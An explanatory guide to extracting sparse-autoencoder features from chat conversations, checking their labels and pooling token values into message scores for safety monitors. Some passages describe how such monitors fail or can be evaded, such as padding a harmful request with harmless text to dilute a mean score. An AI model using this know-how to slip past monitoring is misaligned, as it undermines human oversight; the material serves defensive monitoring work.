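# Reading which interpretable features activate in a chat, and using them to monitor a language model

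## What it means to read features from a chat

A language model converts text into numbers and transforms those numbers, layer by layer, into a prediction of what comes next. The intermediate numbers carry information about the text, such as its topic, its language, or whether a line of code contains a bug. Interpretability researchers, who study the internal workings of neural networks, have built tools that break these numbers into thousands or millions of "features", many of which track a concept a person would recognise. Reading features from a chat means running such a tool over a conversation and recording which features are active at each point, and how strongly. People do this to find out why a model answered as it did, and to build monitors, which score messages and raise an alert when a score passes a threshold.

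The table below shows what a reading of five features could look like for a short chat in which a user types "Is this email a scam?" and the model answers "Yes, probably." The numbers are illustrative, but the layout is standard. Each row is a token, the unit in which the model processes text, which can be a word, a fragment of a word or a punctuation mark. Each column is a feature, and each cell holds that feature's activation, which is how strongly it is present at that token.

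| Token | online scams | email | yes-or-no question | uncertainty | Golden Gate Bridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is | 0 | 0 | 2.1 | 0 | 0 |
| this | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| email | 0 | 6.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| scam | 8.9 | 1.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ? | 3.7 | 0 | 5.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Yes | 2.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| , | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| probably | 1.1 | 0 | 0 | 7.2 | 0 |
| . | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

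Thirty-nine of the 50 cells hold a zero, and a real reading has a far higher share of zeros. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) extracted sets of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features from Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, which is under 0.03% of the smallest set. Public tools usually show colours instead of numbers. For example, Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) displays a feature for online scams by shading text such as "Nigerian Prince" and "spot a scam" in darker or lighter blue.

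### From tokens to features

Inside the model, each token has a vector, a list of numbers that every layer reads and adds to. This vector is called the residual stream, and it carries the information that later layers use to predict the next token. We write h for its value at one token and one layer, and d for how many numbers it contains. In the models discussed here, h depends only on that token and the ones before it, so the "online scams" column shows a zero at "email" because the word "scam" has not yet occurred.

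Some of a layer's neurons, the individual units that compute its output, can be interpreted by finding out what each one responds to, but many can't. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. An alert on that neuron would be useless because nobody could tell which of the four had set it off.

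The leading explanation is superposition. A space with d dimensions can hold only d directions at right angles to one another, but it can hold far more that are nearly at right angles. A model can therefore give each concept its own direction and represent more concepts than it has dimensions. The concepts then interfere with one another somewhat, which is tolerable only if few of them are present at once. In this arrangement, each neuron helps represent many concepts.

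Superposition is still a hypothesis, and it may not fully explain why neurons mix meanings. Bricken and colleagues gave a small calculation in which a mixed neuron produces a lower loss than a neuron with one meaning. Suppose a single neuron can only be on or off, and there are four equally likely kinds of input, each followed by a different next token. If the neuron switches on for only one kind, the model predicts that case perfectly and otherwise splits its probability equally among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If it switches on for two kinds, the model always splits its probability equally between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.7. Training lowers the loss, so it favours the neuron that mixes two meanings.

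A sparse autoencoder (SAE) looks for the directions instead of the neurons. It is a small network, trained separately while the language model stays fixed, that rewrites h as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. Its encoder computes the features, in the notation of Mallagundla and Patel (2026), in *Train on prefill, monitor at decode*:

f(h) = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

Here W_enc is a learned matrix with one row per feature, b_enc is a learned offset, and f(h) is a list of m feature activations, with m much larger than d. Each row of W_enc works as a template, and the better h matches it, the higher the feature's value before σ is applied. The function σ then removes the weak matches. Early SAEs used ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. The SAEs in Gemma Scope 2 use JumpReLU, which gives each feature its own threshold θ, leaves values above θ unchanged, and sets the rest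 to zero. With θ = 2, JumpReLU keeps a value of 3.1 but sets 1.4 to zero, whereas ReLU would keep both.

The decoder runs the other way and rebuilds the original vector:

ĥ = W_dec f(h) + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction in the residual stream, so ĥ is a sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by its activation, plus a constant. Training in the original recipe minimises

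‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ f_i(h)

The first term penalizes poor reconstruction and the second penalizes feature activity. (Templeton and colleagues also multiply each f_i by the length of its decoder column, because an SAE could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking its activations and lengthening its directions.) A larger λ leaves fewer features active, which makes a reading easier to interpret but the reconstruction worse. The usual measure of where an SAE sits on this trade-off is L0, the average number of features active on one input. The sparsity constraint is essential because a d-dimensional vector can be written as a mixture of m directions in infinitely many ways, and requiring few active features narrows the choice.

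The reconstruction ĥ is never exact, and anything the model represents in the reconstruction error, h − ĥ, appears in no column of the table. The SAEs trained on Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65% of the variance in its activations, which leaves up to 35% unexplained. Dictionaries also lack features for some concepts. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs when asked, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary. A zero in a column therefore means that the feature is inactive, but the model may still represent the concept.

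The text used to train an SAE strongly affects which concepts get a feature. Templeton and colleagues found that chemical elements mentioned often in the training data almost always had one, while rare elements did not. In *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Goodfire reported that an SAE trained on real chat logs gave more useful features for chat than one trained on web pages. Goodfire conjectured that this was because many influential features occur on the special tokens that mark off turns (complete messages by the user or the assistant), and web pages don't contain these tokens.

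### Where the labels come from

Training produces features that are numbered but not named. To name a feature, researchers collect passages on which it is active, ask a language model what the passages have in common, and use the answer as the label. For example, GPT-4o mini wrote the label "references to chat systems and technology" for a Gemma 2 2B feature on Neuronpedia, a public platform for browsing features. Some entries on the platform have no label yet.

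A label is a guess from examples, and its quality varies. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) scored labels by how well a language model could predict a feature's activations from the label alone. Among the first five features in one dictionary, a label about words beginning with "w" scored 0.55, one about legal terms scored 0.19, and "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, which is worse than no information. Goodfire found that labels were especially unreliable on special tokens and punctuation, where the labelling model tended to describe the token itself and miss the information about the conversation that the feature stored there. Anyone who relies on a label in a monitor should test it first.

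### Active, influential, predictive

People use a table of feature activations to ask which features are active on the messages, which influenced the reply, and which predict a behaviour that someone is worried about. These questions can have very different answers, and much confusion about feature readings comes from answering one with evidence for another.

The table shows only which features are active. Finding out how they influence the output requires ablation or attribution. Ablation sets a feature to zero (or to some reference value), runs the rest of the model again and measures how the output changes. Attribution estimates that change without a separate run for every feature. Templeton and colleagues compared both methods with plain activation on the prompt "The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is", which Claude 3 Sonnet completes with "Sacramento". The features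 with the largest ablation effects formed a sensible chain: Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles, the Los Angeles Lakers. By activation, the Lakers feature ranked only 70th and the California feature 97th. Three of the ten most active features were among the ten with the largest ablation effects, compared with eight of the ten with the highest attribution. The researchers called the example somewhat cherry-picked, and attribution did not reveal such a clear set of features on some other prompts. Still, the example shows that the most active features can be a poor guide to what produced an answer.

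A monitor needs a score that is high when the behaviour occurs and low when it does not, whether or not the features behind the score caused the reply. Only labelled examples of both cases can show whether a score does this, not a feature's description. When a user asked Claude 3 Sonnet how to make methamphetamine, the feature that contributed most to the word "cannot" in the refusal was one that responds to drugs, credit-card theft, violence and abuse. A monitor that raised an alert whenever this feature was active would probably flag refusals along with the replies it was meant to catch. Templeton and colleagues made the same point about deception features, warning that "knowing about lies" differs from "actually lying in the real world".

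A monitor can also use a direct probe instead of an SAE. A direct probe is a small classifier trained on h itself. In its simplest form, it learns a list of weights w and an offset b from examples with and without the behaviour, and scores each token by w · h + b. It takes less compute to build and run than an SAE, and it can use information that the SAE's reconstruction leaves out. But it needs labelled examples from the start, and its weights don't come with a list of named concepts to inspect. Mallagundla and Patel say it is contested whether SAE features make better classifier inputs than raw activations.

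Some tools already show the different kinds of evidence separately. The interface in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), made for judging whether a person or a machine wrote a text, shades each token by how strongly a feature activates on it. Beside the text, it lists the feature's label, a score for the label, and the feature's contribution to the detector's output. That contribution explains the detector's result, but it isn't evidence of what caused the person or machine to write the text.

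### Timing and error rates

A language model processes a chat in two modes. In prefill, it reads existing text, such as "Is this email a scam?", in one pass. In decode, it generates new text, such as "Yes, probably," one token at a time. The model computes h the same way in both modes because h depends only on the current and earlier tokens. An analyst can therefore run a finished conversation through the model in prefill and read features on both messages at once, but a monitor meant to interrupt a reply has to read them during decode.

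Three measures describe how well a monitor works. Suppose that 1,000 messages include 20 requests for help with fraud.

- Recall is the share of bad cases that the monitor flags. If it flags 16 of the 20, recall is 80%.
- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. If it flags 49 of the other 980, the rate is 5%.
- AUROC is the probability that a random bad case scores higher than a random harmless one. At 90%, a fraud request outscores a harmless message nine times in ten; 50% is chance.

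Even with a false-positive rate of 5%, 49 of the 65 alerts in this example are false, about three in four. That proportion rises as the behaviour gets rarer. AUROC does not show this problem because it does not depend on any particular threshold. This makes it useful for comparing detectors, but two detectors with the same AUROC can differ widely in how much they catch at the false-positive rate an operator can tolerate.

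### How the method developed

Dictionary learning, the family of techniques that includes SAEs, is older than language models and was first applied to small ones. In September 2023 Cunningham and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. A month later Bricken and colleagues broke the 512 neurons of a one-layer model into 4,096 features, published a view of every feature active on each token of 25 texts, and named monitoring as a possible use. It was unclear whether this would work on a large model until 2024, when Anthropic and OpenAI became the first to apply SAEs to their own commercial models, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4, according to *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025). The Anthropic team checked that its features did not simply duplicate neurons, and found that for 82% of the features it sampled, no neuron in an earlier layer had a correlation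 above 0.3. It also said that it had not shown any feature to be useful for safety. In September 2024 Goodfire released a chat interface that let the public talk to Llama-3-8B, see which features had contributed to a reply and change their values. In October the research group Transluce published descriptions of every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and used them in a similar interface, according to *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024).

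Goodfire has since retired its demo, but tools for reading features are now much easier to find. Gemma Scope 2, released in December 2025, provides SAEs for every layer of the Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, and includes tools for the chat-tuned versions. Neuronpedia hosts dictionaries for newer open models, including Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, and lets visitors run their own text through a model to find the features that activate most strongly.

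## Extracting features from a conversation and checking their labels

Neuronpedia's search is enough for checking a few sentences. A monitor needs feature activations from many whole conversations, with each value matched to the right token, so its builder has to run the model and the SAE directly. The steps are short, but a mistake in any of them still produces a table that looks plausible.

### Choosing the model, the layer and the SAE

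An analyst can take activations from the chat model that wrote the reply, or from a second model, a "reader", that is run on the finished conversation. The chat model is the better choice when its weights are available. If its developer offers it only through an API, a reader is the only option. A reader's features show how the reader represents the text. They may classify messages well, but they are not evidence of what happened inside the chat model, even when the two models are closely related, as when the reader is the chat model's base model (the version before chat training).

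Each SAE is trained on one layer of one model, so the choice is often limited to SAEs that already exist. Feature numbers and labels don't carry over to another SAE, even one trained on the same layer and the same text from a different random start. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) retrained SAEs from different random starts on ten models. In five of those models, only 47–63% of features had a close match in another run.

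The layer affects which kinds of feature an analyst finds. Early layers mostly process individual words, and late layers increasingly prepare the next token. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, measured what share of each feature's total activation fell on the 30 tokens that activated it most. In Gemma 3 4B, this share was lower in the middle layers than in early or late ones, so middle-layer features depended less on particular words. However, Goodfire's *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* (2024) advises that classification is likely to work best with wide SAEs early or late in the model, depending on the task. Because the sources differ, the safest course is to try several layers on labelled examples.

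It is also easy to load an SAE for the wrong layer. Google DeepMind counts layers from 0, while Qwen-Scope, a suite described below, lists them from 1. The sample code on Google's page for the 4B chat model, *gemma-scope-2-4b-it*, requests layer 12 from a folder that contains only layers 9, 17, 22 and 29. An SAE applied to a neighbouring layer may run without an error message, because the vectors have the same length and similar contents. Comparing its reconstruction error on ordinary text with the published figure will usually reveal the mismatch.

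For most uses of the Gemma 3 SAEs, Google's page and Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommend an L0 of 30–60 and a dictionary of about 262,000 features, with about 65,000 as an alternative.

### The open suites

You can't tell from a model's name whether its SAE was trained on chats. Google DeepMind first trained Gemma Scope 2 on pretraining-style text. For the chat models, it then continued training on conversations, with user prompts from two public datasets and replies written by the Gemma models. *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* (Goodfire, 2025) released SAEs trained on one of these datasets, LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large collection of real conversations with language models. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) covered newer models, all but one of them base models, and used the team's own pretraining data. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features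 with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covered only chat-tuned models but ran them on educational web pages.

| Suite | Models | Layers | L0 | Text used to train the SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3, 270M to 27B, base and chat | All, with the widest choice at four depths | 10–150 | Pretraining text, then chats for the chat models |
| Goodfire's Llama SAEs | Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B | 19 in the 8B model, 50 in the 70B | 91 and 121 | LMSYS-Chat-1M |
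| Qwen-Scope | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, 1.7B to 35B; only Qwen3.5-27B is a chat version | All | 50 or 100 | Pretraining data |
| Qwen3-Instruct SAE, by He and colleagues | Qwen3 1.7B, 4B and 8B, chat versions | All for 1.7B and 4B, 0–8 for 8B | 80 or 160 (1.7B) | Educational web pages |

Gemma Scope 2 is the easiest starting point for a chat monitor because it has a chat-trained SAE for every layer of five model sizes. Goodfire's suite includes a larger model but covers only one layer of each model. To moderate its API, Goodfire also removed about 30% of the features from its 8B SAE and 3.5% from its 70B SAE. These figures include features that never fire. Most of the harmful features it removed concerned graphic descriptions of criminal content, which is close to what a safety monitor would look for, so a builder should check that a downloaded copy still has the relevant features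 before relying on it.

An SAE trained on a base model or on web pages can still be useful for chats. Google DeepMind cites its own earlier finding that moving an SAE from a base model to the chat version usually doesn't require replacing many features. Reusing base-model SAEs was the practical route for much of the original Gemma Scope, because Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) mainly covered base models and added SAEs for only one chat-tuned size, 9B. But an SAE that wasn't trained on chats has had little chance to learn features for turn boundaries or an assistant's habits.

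### From a chat to stored values

The analyst first rebuilds the exact text that the model processed. The model's chat template wraps each message in markers that show who is speaking and where the turn ends, and it may add a system message. Pasting the messages in as plain text leaves out these markers, and some software adds a second beginning-of-text token to a chat that already has one. Because h depends on all earlier tokens, leaving out the system prompt or an earlier turn can change every later value of h.

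The model then reads the whole conversation in one prefill pass. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes this for Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model. Goodfire generated the replies first and collected activations afterwards, because prefill is much faster per token than decode. One machine with eight GPUs processed 14,000 tokens per second. At this scale, the main risk is attaching an activation to the wrong token. The serving software batches tokens from unrelated conversations together and splits long conversations, so Goodfire had to save each activation's source and position along with its value.

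Next, the SAE encodes each token's h. Google DeepMind built the necessary scaling into Gemma Scope 2's weights, but with other SAEs, the analyst may need to rescale h first. SAEs also differ in how they remove weak matches. Qwen-Scope uses TopK, which keeps only the 50 or 100 largest values on each token, so a feature can drop to zero because other features became stronger, even if its own match with h is unchanged. BatchTopK, which *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) uses as a baseline, applies one limit to a whole batch. With that rule, a message's reading would depend on the other messages in the batch, so a monitor needs a fixed threshold instead.

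The analyst then sorts the tokens into user, assistant and template by where each message starts and ends. A template also contains ordinary words, so filtering out special tokens doesn't remove all of it. *Breaking the Block* (2025) lists "user" and "assistant" among the tokens that control formatting in Llama and Qwen models, and Goodfire found features for repeated text such as the knowledge-cutoff date.

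Template tokens can dominate the results if they are left in the analysis. *Breaking the Block* reports average activations over 1,000 samples for an SAE on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The strongest feature on the marker that opens each speaker's header averaged 7.1, and the next strongest averaged 0.8. The strongest feature on the word "assistant" averaged 0.5. A ranking by highest value would put the marker's strongest feature near the top for every conversation, whatever its subject.

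The first token of the sequence causes a bigger problem. Many language models produce enormous activations there, which act as an attention sink and have little to do with the text. In Llama-3.1-8B, Delisle and Tan found that a single direction accounted for 97% of the variance in activations, but only 3% once they excluded the first position. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) describes a coffee feature that activated about as strongly on the beginning-of-text token as on text about coffee. Some other features had values on that token that were orders of magnitude higher than on any normal text.

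Dropping the first token isn't enough for every model. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the dominant direction still accounted for 99.7% of the variance without that token. A more general rule is to drop any token whose vector is extremely long, as the Qwen Team did when training Qwen-Scope. The other template tokens are worth keeping as a separate group, because Goodfire's earlier work suggested that many influential features occur on them. Which group to use depends on the question. To find refusal features, for example, He et al. kept only the assistant's tokens from a refused hacking request and measured how often and how strongly each feature fired on them.

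The last step is to save the non-zero values. Each record needs the conversation, turn, token position, feature number and value, together with the exact name of the SAE. Raw activations take up much more space. Goodfire's activations for 3 billion tokens took up about 33 terabytes for a single layer, or 11 kilobytes per token. With 50 active features and six bytes for each pair of feature number and value, the saved pairs take up 300 bytes per token. Saving values for each token also makes it possible to decide later how to combine them into a score for a message.

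Qwen-Scope gives an example in which a Qwen3 model answered an English prompt partly in Chinese. When the Qwen Team ranked the features by their activation on the reply, a Chinese-language feature stood out, and suppressing it removed the Chinese text. The ranking was useful only because someone knew what the feature represented.

### How a language model writes the labels

The prompt in *FADE* (2025), a study of feature descriptions, shows how this usually works. The labelling model receives a list of sentences in which braces surround every token that activated the feature. Activations run from 0 to 10, and tokens above 4 get an extra pair of braces. The instructions are to focus on the marked tokens, ignore the rest of the sentence unless absolutely necessary, and not rely on words after a marked token, since these can't have affected its activation.

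This prompt steers the label towards the token and away from its context. A feature that fires on "account" only when someone asks for a password could get a label about bank accounts.

A deeper problem is that the examples all come from text where the feature was active, so they show what triggers it but not what it misses. Suppose a feature fires on phishing emails but not on romance scams. Its top examples would all be about phishing. The label "online scams" would fit them well, and a reader couldn't tell from them that the feature misses romance scams.

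Scoring the label helps only partly. Google DeepMind gives a language model the label and a shuffled list of passages, and asks it to pick the ones that activate the feature. An overly broad label loses points only if the list includes passages that fit the label but don't activate the feature. A random sample of web text may contain no romance scams, for example.

### Text that should activate a feature but doesn't

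Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested how common such misses are. For each feature, they collected 15 passages that activated it and had GPT-4.1-mini write ten new ones like them. The feature's sensitivity is the share of new passages that activate it. They didn't use the feature's label, because a bad label could make a good feature look unreliable.

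Their main test used an SAE with about a million features from the original Gemma Scope. Most features did well, but a good label didn't guarantee that a feature would fire reliably on new passages. Of the 1,347 features with an interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 fired on half of the new passages or fewer, including 23 that fired on a fifth or fewer.

To check whether GPT-4.1-mini had written poor imitations, human judges compared passages with a feature's real examples without knowing where each passage came from. They rated 79% of the passages that had failed to activate the feature as indistinguishable from the real examples, compared with 83% of genuine activating passages.

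Tian and colleagues found that about 6% of well-labelled features had a sensitivity of one half or less, but the share is probably higher among the features a monitor would use. They kept only features that fired at least 15 times in 2 million tokens and still fired on short excerpts, which left 2,061 of the 10,000 they had sampled. This excluded features for rare things that take a long conversation to develop, which a monitor often looks for. In early trials, adding the automatic label to the prompt used to write new passages also made those passages less likely to activate the feature, apparently because some labels were too general. A monitor's builder usually starts from the label, and so should expect more misses than the study found.

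Sensitivity falls as dictionaries get larger. It averaged 0.92–0.94 for SAEs with 65,000 features and 0.85–0.87 for those with a million. One known cause of low sensitivity is feature absorption, in which a general feature stays off because a more specific one activates instead. For example, a "math" feature may not activate on algebra if there is a separate "algebra" feature. Google DeepMind trained Gemma Scope 2 with the Matryoshka method partly to reduce absorption, but Tian and colleagues found that the sensitivity of Matryoshka SAEs also fell as they got larger. Someone who chooses a large dictionary for its precise features may therefore need several of them to cover one concept.

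### Features that respond to words instead of reasoning

A feature can also activate on the expected texts because of something other than the concept in its label. Researchers often find features by comparing two sets of text and picking those that are much more active on one. Ma and colleagues tested this method for finding reasoning features. They compared step-by-step solutions with general web text in 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, and took the 100 features whose activity differed most in each.

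They then found the tokens that activated each feature most, inserted a few into the web text, and measured how much the feature's activation rose. They expressed the rise as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by their pooled standard deviation. They counted a feature as responding if the rise was statistically significant and d was at least 0.2. Between 45% and 90% of the features in each combination responded. This threshold is low, and each feature's result came from the insertion method with the largest effect. Even with d of at least 0.8, conventionally a large effect, the share was 23–66% in the 14 combinations that make up the main results.

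For 248 of the features that did not respond, Gemini 3 Pro tried to write text that activated the feature but contained no reasoning, and paraphrased reasoning that did not activate it. It found enough of these counterexamples that none of the 248 met the researchers' definition of a genuine reasoning feature. Many of the features fired on phrases such as "Let's break down" or "We are given".

Ma and colleagues offer a simple model of why sparse training might favour such cues. Suppose reasoning text has one direction for a recurring word like "wait", with a strength of 1. Another part of the activation has the same total strength, but it varies with the phrasing and is spread over 100 directions, at roughly 0.1 each. If each direction has its own feature, a penalty of λ on the sum of activations lowers every value by λ/2 and sets values smaller than λ/2 to zero. With λ = 0.5, the feature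 for "wait" keeps a value of 0.75, while only about one in 80 of the other values remains nonzero. Real training is more complicated, and a real dictionary could learn features for common combinations of those directions. *Beyond Token Scale* similarly argues that SAEs favour surface features because they learn to reproduce one token's activation at a time.

Three limitations weaken the finding of zero out of 248. Gemini had up to ten rounds to break each feature, so it might have broken many that would work well enough in a monitor. The comparison also mixed reasoning with subject and style, since one of the two reasoning datasets consisted of difficult maths problems. And the model may represent reasoning through many features together, which the study did not rule out. The token-insertion result is more worrying for monitoring, because a few stray words in a harmless message could raise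 an alert.

### A checking routine for one feature

Before using a feature in a monitor, a builder can test it on five kinds of text.

| Text | Example for a feature labelled "online scams" | Possible fault |
|---|---|---|
| New matching text | Requests to write phishing emails, fake shop pages and romance scams | Misses part of the concept |
| Near misses | A bank's advice on avoiding fraud; a genuine prize notification | Responds to the topic or to certain words |
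| Paraphrases | The same requests without words like "scam", "fraud" or "urgent" | Depends on those words |
| Another language | The same requests in Spanish or Hindi | Works only in English |
| Ordinary chats | Several thousand conversations that have nothing to do with scams | Fires too often |

The matching texts should be based on a written definition of the behaviour, because texts based on the feature's top examples would miss the same cases those examples miss. Each text should go through the chat template twice, once as a user message and once as a reply, since the feature may respond differently in each. Ten examples are too few to show that a feature is reliable. If it fires on all ten, its true miss rate could still be as high as 26% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). If it fires on fifty out of fifty, that limit falls to 6%.

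The builder has to decide in advance which near misses should count. A feature that fires on a bank's fraud advice fits the label "online scams", but it would be a poor choice for catching people who run scams. It takes little extra work to also insert the tokens that activate the feature most strongly into unrelated messages, as Ma and colleagues did.

A feature's firing rate should be measured on real chats, per message as well as per token. Published rates may not match, because Google DeepMind left out special tokens when computing them for Gemma Scope 2, and rates for other SAEs may come from web text. A low rate per token can also mean a high rate per message. A feature that fires on 0.1% of tokens would appear at least once in 39% of 500-token replies if its firings were independent. In practice they cluster, so the real share is lower, but a monitor that raises an alert on any non-zero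 value would still raise too many to be usable. Measuring the firing rate also helps catch wrong labels. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* reports that a feature labeled as discussions of climate change and its impacts was active on more than 96% of tokens.

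## Combining token values into a score for a message

An SAE gives each feature a value at every token, but a monitor raises alerts about whole messages. A 500-token reply has 500 values for each feature, most of them zero, and the builder has to reduce them to one number before setting a threshold. Researchers call this step pooling. The pooling rule can change which of two features looks stronger, and it largely determines how well a monitor works on long messages.

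### The pooling rules

Suppose feature A has the values 0, 0, 9, 0, 0, 0 over a six-token message, and feature B has the values 2, 2, 1, 2, 2, 2. A might track a rare word and B a formal tone. The table shows each feature's score under seven rules, first for these six tokens and then after adding 54 tokens on which neither feature fires. T is the number of tokens, and a_t is the feature's value at token t.

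| Rule | Formula | A, 6 tokens | B, 6 tokens | A, 60 tokens | B, 60 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | max a_t | 9 | 2 | 9 | 2 |
| Sum | Σ a_t | 9 | 11 | 9 | 11 |
| Mean | (1/T) Σ a_t | 1.5 | 1.83 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| Count above a threshold c | number of tokens with a_t > c (here c = 0) | 1 | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| Last token | a_T | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Highest rolling mean | largest mean over any w tokens in a row (here w = 3) | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
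| Softmax-weighted mean | Σ p_t a_t, with p_t proportional to exp(a_t/φ) (here φ = 5) | 4.93 | 1.86 | 0.84 | 0.26 |

On the six tokens, maximum, rolling mean and softmax rank A first, while sum, mean, count and last token rank B first. Both rankings are valid, because containing a strong instance of the concept is different from having the concept throughout the message.

The maximum suits events that need to happen only once, such as a reply that gives away a password, but one spurious firing can set the score for the whole message. The mean suits properties that last through a message, such as tone or language. The 54 extra tokens cut both means tenfold, so both features pass a threshold of 1 on the short message but not on the long one.

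Sum and count rise with both the length of the message and how much of it involves the concept. Count ignores how far a value exceeds the threshold c, so the choice of c matters. If c is zero, a value just above zero counts as much as a 9. Last-token pooling relies on h at the last token containing the relevant information from the whole message, which is possible because h there depends on all earlier tokens. In a chat, the last token is often the marker that closes the turn. If the builder strips template tokens, the score will instead be the value at the last token of the text, such as a full stop.

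The rolling mean and the softmax both lie between the maximum and the mean. The rolling mean equals the maximum when the window is one token long, and the mean when the window is as long as the message. In the example, A scores higher for windows of up to four tokens, the two features tie at five, and B scores higher at six. The softmax gives more weight to tokens with higher values. It is close to the maximum when φ is small and close to the mean when φ is large.

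An attention rule learns the weights from labelled examples. It works on the activation vectors h_t themselves and has two learned vectors, q and v:

score = Σ p_t (v · h_t), where p_t = exp(q · h_t) / Σ_s exp(q · h_s)

The vector v measures how strongly each token indicates the concept, and q determines how much that token counts toward the message's score. Unlike the rules in the table, this one needs training data from the start.

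Ember, an API that Goodfire launched in December 2024 for Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, implements four of the rules. *Accessing Features*, Goodfire's documentation, describes an inspect function that takes a list of chat messages and ranks features by "frequency", "mean", "max" or "sum". The default is frequency, the number of tokens on which a feature is active, which ranks B above A and tends to put features that fire on nearly everything at the top. The function also pools over all the messages it receives, so it doesn't score the reply separately. Passing in only the reply would change its activations, because they depend on the user's message. Another function, activations, returns every feature's activation on each token, so a builder can pool each turn separately.

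It is unclear whether Ember still accepts requests. In April 2025, Goodfire added a note to the launch announcement describing Ember as a general-purpose platform for many kinds of model and the Llama version as an early application. Because Goodfire released its Llama SAEs, a builder can compute all four numbers without Ember.

### Long messages

The longer a message gets, the more chances there are for a spurious firing to set its maximum. If a feature passes the alert threshold on a share p of harmless tokens, and tokens are independent, the chance that a harmless message of T tokens raises an alert is

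1 − (1 − p)^T

If a monitor flags a message when any token exceeds the threshold, and each harmless token independently has a 0.01% chance of doing so, the chance of a false positive is 1.0% for 100 tokens, 9.5% for 1,000 tokens and 63% for 10,000. A builder who sets the threshold on short chat messages and then runs the monitor on long reports could therefore see the false-positive rate rise from 1% to 63% with the same feature and model.

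Raising the threshold reduces false positives but also lowers recall. To keep the false-positive rate at 1% for 1,000-token replies, only about one in 100,000 harmless tokens can pass the threshold. Measuring such a rare event takes a lot of text, because a million harmless tokens would contain only about ten cases.

Firings cluster, so the real rate per message is lower than the formula gives. The builder has to measure it by counting alerts on ordinary messages of the length the monitor will process.

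Requiring two tokens above the threshold instead of one would reduce the 9.5% to about 0.5% if tokens were independent. The actual reduction is smaller because firings often cluster. The rule also misses any behaviour that shows up on only one token. A rolling mean over 40 tokens has a similar effect, since an isolated spike raises it only slightly.

The mean has the opposite problem, because inactive tokens dilute it. If a feature reads 9 on 20 tokens of a 100-token message and 0 on the rest, its mean is 1.8. With the same 20 tokens in a 2,000-token message, the mean is 0.09. Someone could therefore try to get a harmful request past a monitor based on the mean by surrounding it with harmless text. Sums accumulate weak background activity, so a feature that averages 0.05 per token on any text reaches 5 on a 100-token message and 50 on a 1,000-token one. Separate thresholds for different ranges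 of message length are a simple partial remedy for the sum, count and maximum.

### A comparison on high-stakes conversations

The most direct evidence on pooling comes from probes trained on a model's activations. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) built monitors to detect conversations in which a model's output could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical or investment advice. They trained the probes on about 8,000 messages written by GPT-4o, using activations from one layer of Llama-3.3-70B. They tested six pooling rules on six other datasets, which included real conversations with an assistant, medical records and messages about mental health.

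The attention, softmax and mean probes did best. Attention was slightly better overall, but softmax scored slightly higher on the final test sets. The last-token probe did poorly throughout. The maximum and rolling mean probes (the latter with a window of 40 tokens) nearly matched the best probes on one dataset of medical dialogues, the smallest of the six, with 360 examples.

McKenzie and colleagues suggest that judging the stakes often requires context from the whole conversation, and the three best rules use every token. They think the maximum rule may have done better on the medical dialogues because specific words reveal the stakes there. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment didn't test either one.

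Their hand-written test prompts show how the attention probe can fail. The probe rated a message about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, but not after the researchers removed the word "emergency". Putting a request for instructions on harassing people after a request for a Barcelona itinerary lowered the score, much as adding harmless text lowers a mean. In another prompt, v gave the word "jammer" a high score, but q gave more weight to "research" and "purposes", so the probe classified the message as low-stakes. Learned weights can thus cause an error that fixed weights can't, by giving the most weight to harmless words.

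A monitor with a good pooling rule can still be too weak to use alone. The attention probe reached an average AUROC of 0.916 on the test sets, but it caught only 43% of high-stakes cases at a false-positive rate of 1%, compared with 55% for the best language-model monitor. McKenzie and colleagues therefore recommend using such probes as a first filter that needs little compute, allows many false positives, and passes uncertain cases to a language model.

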